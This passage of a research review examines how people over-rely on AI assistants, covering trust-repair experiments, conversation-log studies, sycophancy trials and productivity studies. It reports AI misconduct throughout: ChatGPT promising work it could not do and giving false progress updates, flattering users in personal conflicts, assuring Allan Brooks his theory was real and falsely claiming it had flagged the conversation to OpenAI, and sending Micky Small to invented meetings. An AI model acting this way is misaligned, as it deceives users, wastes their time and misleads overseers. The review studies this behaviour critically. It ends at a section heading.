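All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. The ratings suggest that a chatbot keeps more credibility when it corrects itself than when somebody else corrects it. They don't establish Sen and Lee's stronger conclusion, that a chatbot can correct itself without damaging its credibility. Participants rated Drew only at the end, and every group saw Drew make a mistake, so the experiment did not measure trust in Drew without one. The degrees of freedom in the main tests imply that the tests included only 102 of the 120 participants.

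Even so, the result is a reasonable guide to what happens when an assistant corrects a mistake unprompted. Drew supplied the correct information, which is more than promising "I'll be more careful from now on". The result doesn't show whether that promise alone would have raised the ratings, and the evidence on promises comes mostly from studies of robots.

### Promises after an error

Robot researchers have studied promises alongside apologies, denials and explanations as ways to repair trust. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which 164 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot loaded boxes by serial number and the participant checked its work. The researchers programmed the robot to pick some wrong boxes and then make one of four statements. The promise was "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

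Promises seem to help a little at first and less as mistakes accumulate. Wadley (2023) reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that in a later experiment, none of the four statements fully repaired trust after three mistakes. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), one researcher's summary of a series of such experiments, adds that after repeated errors, apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, while denials did worst. It also reports that when a human-like robot and a machine-like one both made promises, people thought the human-like one was less benevolent. If this holds for chatbots, a warm human persona could make a promise less persuasive, but the summary says the effect of human likeness varies.

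In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot make a mistake and then apologise or promise to do better during a simulated office evacuation. These statements could repair trust, but much depended on when the robot made them. In a follow-up, *When Should a Robot Apologize*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) again found that a delayed statement worked better than an early one. A chatbot typically makes its promise in the reply to the complaint, which may be the less effective moment.

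A promise can also backfire. In an online study, *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) found that participants' trust fell significantly more when a robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, concludes that users respond poorly to systems that promise to improve and then do not. Sen and Lee cite robot research in which a visible improvement in behaviour raised trust above its original level, while no promise or apology fully restored it.

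Few of these studies measured what people did, but *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) did. In it, 82 people played a shooting game against a small robot called Echo. Before the third round Echo said, "I promise I won't immobilize you," and then immobilised the participant's spaceship. It either presented this as a mistake or gloated about it, and afterwards either apologised or denied having done it. The participant then received the same weapon. Immobilising Echo in revenge earned only about 58 points, while the alternative earned about 90 on average. Participants were more likely to take revenge if Echo had gloated or if it denied the act.

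Every participant in that study heard the original promise, so the study does not show how the promise affected their trust. Echo's apologies also ended with "It won't happen again", so the effect of the apology includes the effect of a second promise. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also includes a statement that combines an apology with a promise, "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again", which is almost exactly what a chatbot writes.

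The findings probably carry over to chatbots in part. Once people see that a promise has failed, they are probably no more forgiving of a chatbot than of a robot. But the participant in the warehouse saw the wrong box within moments, and Echo's victim saw her ship stop. Many of an assistant's failures go unnoticed for hours or forever, so users will probably lose trust in its promises more slowly than these experiments suggest. A chatbot can also follow a broken promise with an explanation written for that user, while the robots had only a few fixed sentences.

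Like an assistant without a scheduler, the warehouse robots sometimes made promises they could not keep. A robot would promise to do better, and the researchers' program would then make it pick another wrong box. The participants did not know that the robot was unable to keep its promise. The researchers asked them how much they trusted the robot, but not whether they would have left a box unchecked because of what it said.

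No published experiment seems to have measured how far people rely on a promise that a language-model assistant could not keep. Neither of the two recent chatbot studies, by Ashktorab and colleagues and by Sen and Lee, tested the effect of a promise. Such an experiment would need one group whose assistant promises to remind them of an appointment but cannot, a second whose assistant promises a reminder and sends it, and a third whose assistant says that it cannot send reminders. Comparing how many people in each group set their own alarm would show how much the promise changed their behaviour. The researchers would also have to wait until the next day and give participants something to lose by missing the appointment, which a 15-minute online session does not allow.

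## Over-reliance in everyday use

Over-reliance is easiest to see when there is one piece of advice, one decision and a correct answer. Everyday conversations with an assistant often have none of these. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this makes the usual measures of over-reliance, which come from older research on how people take advice from each other, a poor fit for chatbots.

Suppose an assistant advises a user to decline a job offer because of the long commute. She accepts the job, but only after citing the commute to negotiate two days a week at home. A researcher who counted how often people follow recommendations would record no reliance, although the assistant's argument changed the terms of her job. If she later regrets taking the job, it is unclear whether she relied on the assistant too much or too little.

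For cases like this, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome. By their definition, a user over-relies if she relies on the assistant and does not get what she wanted. She under-relies if she does not rely on it and fails when only relying on it would have worked. This makes the classification depend partly on luck. Somebody who follows dangerous medical advice and recovers anyway would count as having relied appropriately, while somebody who takes sensible career advice just before a recession would count as having over-relied. The definition suits promises better, because a user who asks for a reminder at nine either gets it or doesn't.

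Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known harms are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. They may be right, but a lack of measures is not evidence that over-reliance is common. They also had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures, and counted an entry as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. But the database covers AI of every kind and includes only reported cases, so it can't show how often ordinary users over-rely on AI.

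### Conversation logs

In the largest log study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic analysed its own product. The researchers used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or if the user hands moral judgments to the assistant or lets it take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's own values.

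Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

In some conversations, the assistant wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic interest, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users came back for the next message, and many seemed to send the text unchanged. In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the assistant rarely made things up outright. More often, it enthusiastically confirmed something the user already suspected.

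Sharma and colleagues also searched the same conversations for signs that users had actually acted on a false belief or regretted following the assistant. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%, about one in 5,600. Some users had sent a message the assistant drafted, then returned to complain that it didn't sound like them.

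Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the classifier could also have overcounted. Its rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Because so few conversations qualify, even a low rate of false alarms could account for a good part of the count.

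The method also misses a lot of ordinary over-reliance. A first filter removed purely technical conversations, so a user who pasted a faulty formula into her accounts would probably not appear in the results. The researchers also classified each conversation separately to protect privacy. If an assistant promised a reminder on Monday and the user complained in a new chat on Tuesday, the method would not connect the two.

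In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues warn that the mix of users who choose to rate conversations may have changed over that year.

### Questions that ask for a verdict

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, focused on how people phrase subjective personal questions. They count asking "Does this text mean that she is upset?" as treating the assistant as an oracle, but not asking for several ways to read the text. They make the same distinction for moral judgments, choices and writing. For writing, asking the assistant to write a message counts, but asking it to improve a draft does not.

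A language model sorted about 69,000 prompts from two public collections, one from 2023 and 2024 and the other from 2026. More than 90% of questions about somebody's feelings or about right and wrong were oracle questions, compared with about 45% of requests for help with a choice. In the 2026 collection, people under 34 asked oracle questions more often than older people, and men more often than women.

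Public collections contain many unusual users, so Cheng, Lam and colleagues also asked people to donate their own chat histories. The 52 donors contributed 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose over the period, with a correlation of 0.80 between time and share. The correlation measures how steadily the share rose, not how much.

Asking for a verdict is also not quite the same as relying on it. Cheng, Lam and colleagues themselves cite research on coin flips in which people's reactions to the result revealed what they already wanted. A user who asks "Should I quit my job?" may be doing something similar, and feel only relief or disappointment at the answer. "Write a text telling her I can't make it" also counts as an oracle request, although the user has already made the decision and may just want to save a minute. The histories can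 show that the same people changed how they asked, which Sharma and colleagues' single conversations cannot.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys can cover people and situations that logs leave out, but they depend on memory. Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested that memory directly by asking the people who donated the histories to describe their AI use before seeing an analysis of it. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most.

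Donors were more likely to forget asking for decisions than asking for perspectives. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent uses, the donor left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the more independent roles. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

This is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how often they check an assistant's answers. Checking sounds responsible, as asking for perspectives does, so people probably say they do it more often than they really do. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording checks directly, for example by counting clicks on sources, though a click doesn't show that somebody read the page.

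Self-reports are still the only way to learn whether people are content with their use. After seeing the analysis, 25 donors said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they wanted and four said less. Nineteen wanted to treat it less as an oracle. The donors are not typical users, since all had had at least 50 conversations and were willing to share data about them. Of the 139 people who qualified for the study, 87 did not complete it. The analysis may also have prompted some of the regret by sorting questions according to whether the donor was asking to be told what to do or working things out.

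### Flattering advice in personal conflicts

Experiments can show how an assistant's reply affects people, because they randomly assign which reply each person gets. The best-known experiments on everyday advice are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*.

In one study, researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided each time that the poster was. The models, which included GPT-4o, still approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. Most of these models are now old, so current products may do better or worse.

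Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they recalled a similar conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference in ratings between the approving and disapproving versions.

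| Conflict | What else varied | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined | Supposed author, AI or human | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Participant's own | Nothing | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. People know more about their own conflicts than about a story they have just read, and probably have firmer opinions about them, so the results for imagined conflicts probably overstate a chatbot's effect on someone in a real one. But an effect of half a point on willingness to apologise is a fair amount for one short conversation.

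None of the experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more humble, or both. It is also unknown how the approving chatbot compares with no chatbot at all.

It is also hard to call all of these effects over-reliance. The Reddit community's verdict provides a rough standard for the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

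Ratings of intentions are weaker evidence than actions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues got a little closer to behaviour by analysing letters that participants wrote to the other person but presumably never sent. Among participants who got the disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the approving ones.

In the experiment that varied the supposed author, participants trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Users who say they are skeptical of a chatbot's opinions may therefore be influenced as much as users who trust it. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to return for similar advice, so neither ratings nor repeat visits are good evidence that advice has helped.

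### Asking a machine and asking a person

Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested whether people ask more of an AI than of a person. In their experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with what they believed was either an AI or another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI sent a higher share of oracle messages (20.0% compared with 11.1%).

The supposed participant was a language model imitating a person, including delays. Cheng, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that its style may have differed from that of the AI that was identified as such, which could explain some of the gap. People may also have good reasons to ask less of a stranger, who might be offended at being told to make their decisions. The experiment shows that people approach an AI differently from someone they believe is human, but not that they ask too much of the AI.

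They also analysed data from a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, about one message in a hundred more than the 4.4% to the balanced one. Flattery is evidently not the only thing that prompts such questions, since a chatbot that expressed strong opinions against the user's own had about the same effect. This may be because people ask for a verdict more often when they have learned to expect one.

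### Following wrong instructions

Earlier studies of how people handle wrong answers were small. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people use two assistants based on GPT-4 for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. Only one of the assistants could use the software's documentation. When a participant asked how to make a shape move in a zigzag, the other directed them to a "zigzag" menu option that PowerPoint did not have.

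Ten of the 16 participants could not match wrong instructions to anything on their screen, and only a few recognised that the assistant might have made something up. Nobody completed a task. Half still thought the plain assistant's help with PowerPoint was accurate, while the researchers scored its accuracy at 37.5%. Some blamed themselves, saying they didn't know the software well enough. A user whose reminder never arrives might similarly suspect her phone's settings.

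Sixteen people, most of them recruited through a university, are too few to estimate a rate, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Newer assistants probably invent fewer menu options, but we would still need to know what people do when an assistant is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) have since studied this with far more people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*.

Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants had to work alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

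Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for each right answer and told how they had done.

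Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. The accuracy figures fit this description, but they would also fit people who thought about the question, were unsure and reasonably assumed that the chatbot knew better. Chatbots usually get such puzzles right, and nobody warned the participants that this one had been instructed to give wrong answers. But these answers are easy to check. Adding a ten-cent ball to a bat that costs a dollar more gives $1.20, so at least some participants must have skipped a check that takes a few seconds.

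People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its answers unchecked, as were people who scored lower on reasoning ability or on enjoyment of effortful thinking. This is some of the better evidence on who checks answers, because it comes from performance rather than from what people say they do. But participants had very little to lose by getting a puzzle wrong, and they might be more careful with a tax return.

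### Well-placed reliance and too little of it

The gain of 25 points reflects reliance as much as the loss of 15 does. If both effects stayed the same however often the chatbot erred, people would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. If it was right on half the questions, they would gain five points overall. People would probably adjust if it failed that often, so this is only a rough guide.

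Relying on a tool can be sensible even if people lose a skill as a result. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS, and they don't consider her any less in control of her life. They also say deferring to someone else's judgment is not harmful in itself. Most conversations in their sample raised no serious concern, though the assistant's answers in them may still have been wrong.

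There is also evidence that people sometimes rely on AI too little. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a machine make a mistake ignore its advice even when it is accurate. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study also lost a little accuracy by overruling the model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated the quality of the same reply lower when it was attributed to an AI rather than a person.

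Under-reliance is probably under-counted because most of these methods are bad at detecting it. Someone who never asks an assistant about a worrying letter from their landlord leaves no conversation to analyse, and nobody reports a good answer that went unread as an incident. Logs and incident databases therefore mostly record over-reliance. Experiments with a control group, like those of Shaw and Nave, can detect both over-reliance and under-reliance.

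### Answers and promises

Nearly all of this research is about answers, advice and drafts, and none of it measured reliance on promises. Sharma and colleagues come closest in describing the most dependent users, some of whom worried about reaching a message limit or losing a conversation. These users were counting on the assistant to be available and to remember, but the researchers did not examine whether it had promised either.

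The results on answers apply only partly to promises. Shaw and Nave's participants could have found the error by thinking harder, but a user cannot work out whether a reminder exists just by thinking about it, which makes uncritical reliance on promises more likely. But people have learned from other people that promises are sometimes broken, and they may set an alarm for an important appointment even when a person or an assistant has promised to remind them.

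Donated chat histories could provide a first estimate of how often people wait for work that an assistant has promised to do later. They cover years of the same person's conversations, so a researcher could search them for these promises and then for messages like "Is it ready yet?" in the following hours or days, including in other chats. The estimate would be too low, because many people who wait never ask.

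## Time lost to waiting, checking and repeated correction

In *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT subscriber describes asking GPT-4o for help with equations in fluid dynamics. It offered to run simulations and said they would take 10 to 20 days. It gave progress updates and preliminary conclusions, announced that it had finished, and then delayed for more than a week, saying it was double-checking the results. After nearly a month, it wrote that it could not run the simulations.

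### Waiting for work that is not under way

People do other things while they wait, so a month of waiting is not a month of lost work. The TechRadar editor watched a television series while he waited for his spreadsheet. A wait does more harm when other work depends on the result. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a programmer named Andrew wrote that he was getting desperate because he had problems to solve and ChatGPT kept promising to return with finished code.

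People who need the help most can also wait longer. Another user in that thread relied on ChatGPT to compensate for ADHD, a brain injury and memory problems. They tended to lose track of promised deliveries and might realise only weeks later that one had never come. They put the number of such cases at more than 1,000, presumably a rough guess.

Asking for progress takes time too, and a reassuring answer prolongs the wait. A second user in the simulations thread wanted text for a website and heard several times a day that it was an hour or two away. At the user's request, ChatGPT wrote a timeline, which began with the request on 22 October 2024 and listed missed deadlines on the 26th and the 29th. The user asked at least five more times after that. When the user finally demanded whatever was finished, ChatGPT produced two paragraphs that reworded the information the user had supplied. (The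 dates come from the chatbot, so they are only as reliable as its other statements.)

Some people do get their work by asking how it is going. One of Andrew's readers found that "How's it going?" usually sent ChatGPT straight back to the task. The work begins only when the user asks, so the earlier waiting achieved nothing. Another reader tried this for two days and received only more promises.

A third user in the simulations thread lost time by repeatedly correcting the same failure. ChatGPT had promised a radio play in the style of a German detective series and reported on its progress for about a month. It then offered a sample as proof, but the first link could not be clicked, and the second looked like a Google Drive address but did not work. After more complaints, ChatGPT switched to Dropbox and promised to check the link before sending it, but that link also failed. It eventually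 wrote that it could not upload files. If that was true, no correction could have helped.

Other users had to redo the work. The TechRadar editor got his table by having ChatGPT transcribe one page at a time and loading the resulting files into Google Sheets himself. The subscriber in the fluid dynamics case also had to discard the invented results and anything based on them.

A false promise can also keep people from choosing something better. ChatGPT told the TechRadar editor that Google Docs could extract text from his photographs, but it strongly recommended its own method, promising "No mangled names. No missing dates." Google Docs might have struggled with the dense tables too, but he would have found out the same day. The person waiting to hear the radio play paid for an extra month of ChatGPT to see the result, and later wrote that knowing the truth would have changed their decisions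 about both their time and the subscription. In *Lying and false promises day after day*, a user waited days for an audio transcript that ChatGPT kept promising for the next day. ChatGPT had said in another chat that it couldn't transcribe long recordings, and a reply in the thread pointed to an OpenAI service for developers that could.

The only deadlines missed in these accounts are those ChatGPT gave for its own work. Nobody mentions a lost job application or a late tax return, although an empty promise could easily cause either.

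Nobody has verified these stories, and they come from a self-selected group, since users who received their files promptly had no reason to post. Several of the complaints also concern GPT-4o, which is now old. The accounts establish that the pattern exists, and their similar details make it unlikely that all the users misunderstood what had happened. They don't show how common it is, but judging by the chat logs that Tang and colleagues examined, it appears to have been rare as a share of all messages in 2023 and 2024.

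### When a refusal is worth more than a promise

Suppose a user needs a table for a report and could make it herself in three hours. An assistant promises to make it for her. If it does, the table arrives within an hour and she spends half an hour checking it. If it doesn't, she waits until she begins to doubt the promise, spends half an hour in total asking about progress, and then makes the table herself. Each hour of delay also adds the equivalent of half an hour's work, because she has to hurry or stay late.

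Let *p* be the chance that the assistant keeps its promise and *w* the number of hours she waits before giving up. Her expected cost, in hours of work, is

0.5*p* + (1 − *p*)(3 + 0.5 + 0.5*w*)

The table gives this cost for different values of *p* and *w*.

| Chance that the promise is kept | Gives up after 1 hour | Gives up after 4 hours | Gives up after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
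| 50% | 2.25 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 3.65 | 5.00 | 8.60 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 5.50 | 9.50 |

If the assistant refuses immediately, she spends three hours making the table herself. If she would wait four hours before giving up, a promise is better than a refusal only if the assistant keeps it more than half the time. If she would wait twelve, that rises to more than 72% of the time. If a friendly update persuades her to wait twelve hours instead of four for a table that nobody is making, she loses the equivalent of another four hours' work to the extra wait.

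A refusal is even more useful if it comes with a good alternative. If she could get the table from another tool with one hour of work, a refusal that mentions the tool means she spends one hour instead of three. Even if she would have turned to that tool after a failed four-hour wait, the assistant would have to keep its promise more than five times out of six for the promise to be better than the refusal.

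These numbers are invented, and the delay matters most. If she can start the table late without harm, a promise that the assistant keeps only one time in five is still slightly better than a refusal, because she loses just the half hour she spent asking.

The user has to guess *p*, but if the promise is empty, she loses the time in the bottom row, however confident she feels. About a third of the promises in the benchmark by Tang and colleagues were empty even with a scheduler, so the assistants could have kept at most 68%. At that rate, she would do better with the promise than with a refusal if she gave up after four hours, but worse if she waited twelve. This is only a rough guide, because the promises came from small models and covered many kinds of request.

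### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also lose time without noticing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. The developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

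The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. In the labelled screen recordings, developers with access to AI spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% on the typical task but 24% in total hours. The confidence interval around the 19% just included zero when calculated with a statistical method suited to such a small group. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data are also consistent with AI having helped on anything from 3% to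 82% of the tasks. The finding that developers misjudged AI's benefit is less sensitive to these problems, because they would have overestimated it by about 20 percentage points even if AI had made no difference.

The trial is evidence that developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, but it did not study false promises. The developers could see the code that the AI produced, and when they waited, the work was actually under way. Still, the result makes people's own estimates of the time AI saves them weak evidence. It may also help explain why people keep using an assistant that has slowed them down, though the trial did not test this.

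METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed some of the largest savings. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers did other work while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record.

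METR now thinks that AI probably made developers faster by early 2026. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the follow-up gives no evidence that people have become better at judging how much time they save. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's staff, who were familiar with the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

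### The cost of checking and repair

Most figures for time spent on checking come from surveys by companies with something to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers by an institute that the AI company Glean sponsored, with academics taking part. The workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours do not already account for this, the net gain is about five hours. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Workday in which most people reported saving one to seven hours a week, with rework taking up nearly 40% of the time saved. In TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, 39% of 8,316 users surveyed by another AI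 vendor, Use.AI, said that checking the AI's work took longer than doing the task themselves.

A university survey, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), provides more independent evidence on the savings. It found that 33% of American workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said eight hours or more. These figures are also self-reported, and the 20,275 workers surveyed came from an online panel rather than a random sample.

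OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares models with experts on realistic work tasks, measured how long it takes to review AI output. According to Lijo, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, so working with GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. OpenAI counted only the model's time when it announced that models could do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts.

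Newer models' output will need less redoing, so the 1.12 figure is probably out of date. But if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a perfect model that answered instantly could make the work at most about 3.7 times as fast.

Measured savings can still be substantial. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 96 Google engineers in which AI cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, although the confidence interval was wide. Other experiments that Lijo reviews show why time and quality should be considered together. Physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI but reasoned better. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly took 18% less time but gave wrong answers 13.9 percentage points more often. A group that also received an overview of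 prompting saved 30% of the time but was wrong 24.5 points more often. Lijo calculates that AI was worth using on that task only if somebody could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

Some of the time people save is time they do not spend checking. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) used logs to measure how long workers took to submit a job application after an AI tool had drafted the cover letter. Among workers with below-median writing ability, 68% averaged less than a minute, as did 51% of those above the median. Less than a minute may be enough to check a cover letter, but not a table of 250 names and dates.

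Lijo's mathematical model shows that too little checking can lose more time than it saves. In one example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error, and an error that gets through takes ten hours to repair later. If the AI makes mistakes ten times as often as the worker believes, but the worker still thinks some checking is worthwhile, the worker saves about 12 minutes on the task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once later repairs are included. Often somebody else has to make those repairs, so the worker may see only the 12 minutes saved.

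It is also hard to know when to stop checking. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), engineering professor Karen Feigh points out that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but someone looking for errors doesn't know whether there are any to find. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding an error. Users can't rely on the assistant's claim that it has checked everything, because agents often claim complete reviews that they did not carry out.

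## When reliance costs more than time

A user who waits for a spreadsheet that never arrives mostly loses time. In 2025, three people relied on ChatGPT for things that mattered far more to them: a scientific discovery, a promised soulmate and help in a crisis. All three were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Severe cases made up a very small share of the conversations Anthropic analysed, so these three people are not typical users. But other people have read long stretches of their transcripts, so it is possible to distinguish what ChatGPT wrote from what happened afterwards.

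### Allan Brooks and the reports to OpenAI

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He had used it for nearly two years for emails and recipes. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which sets out his case against OpenAI, describes how the conversation turned to a theory of numbers that change over time. ChatGPT called the theory revolutionary and said it could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was.

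Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day. He warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies about the danger he thought he had found. He stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%.

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange of about a million words. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Adler found ChatGPT repeating such claims, for example that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". According to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*,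 when asked for proof, ChatGPT said that the conversation had automatically set off a moderation flag and that it had also triggered the flag manually.

The first of these statements was an empty commitment and the others were false action claims. Adler writes that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and has no access to the system that flags conversations for OpenAI. Although he had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. The claims were plausible partly because OpenAI does have software that flags conversations. Adler says that some of this software could have detected how ChatGPT was validating Brooks, but that it was not connected to the rest of the company's safety process.

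Despite the false reports, Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, repeatedly and in detail. Adler found their answers largely generic or irrelevant, including one that offered advice on personalisation settings.

Brooks alleges damage to his career, reputation, finances and relationships. Nearly all of it would have come from his belief in the discovery, which he had given up before he asked ChatGPT to report anything. He lost some more time to the false reports and, presumably, what trust he had left. The transcript and OpenAI's answer to Adler show that ChatGPT made the claims and that they were false, but the losses are so far only alleged. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

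### Micky Small and the promised meetings

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, used ChatGPT to work on her scripts. Bond (2026) tells her story for the American broadcaster NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT told Small that it had been with her through several lifetimes. It later told her that she would meet her soulmate on 27 April, just before sunset, at a bench in a nature reserve near Santa Barbara. Writing as if it were the soulmate, it added, "That's where I'll be waiting."

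Small visited the place beforehand and found no bench. ChatGPT replied that it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. On the day, she dressed up and waited there until well after sunset, while ChatGPT told her to be patient. When she asked what had happened, it dropped its persona and apologised, saying that nothing was going to happen in real life. It soon resumed the persona and said the soulmate had not been ready. It then promised a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May at 3:14 p.m., and Small went there too.

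These promises were much easier to check than most because ChatGPT gave a place and a time to the minute, and Small checked the first one in advance. But whenever a detail turned out to be wrong, ChatGPT gave an explanation that kept its next promise believable, as it had for the TechRadar editor waiting for his table.

Small lost about two months to these conversations, often spending more than ten hours a day on them, and she was devastated after the evening at the beach. She mentions no financial loss. She had worked as a counsellor on a crisis line, so experience with people in distress does not seem to protect people from this.

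She gave NPR transcripts that include the first invitation and a later exchange in which ChatGPT admitted it had led her "there twice". Other parts of the story rest on her account, including her statement that she never asked for role-play. OpenAI told Bond that it had trained its models to respond with care and that a model released in October 2025 was better at detecting signs of delusion and mania.

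### Zane Shamblin and the promised human

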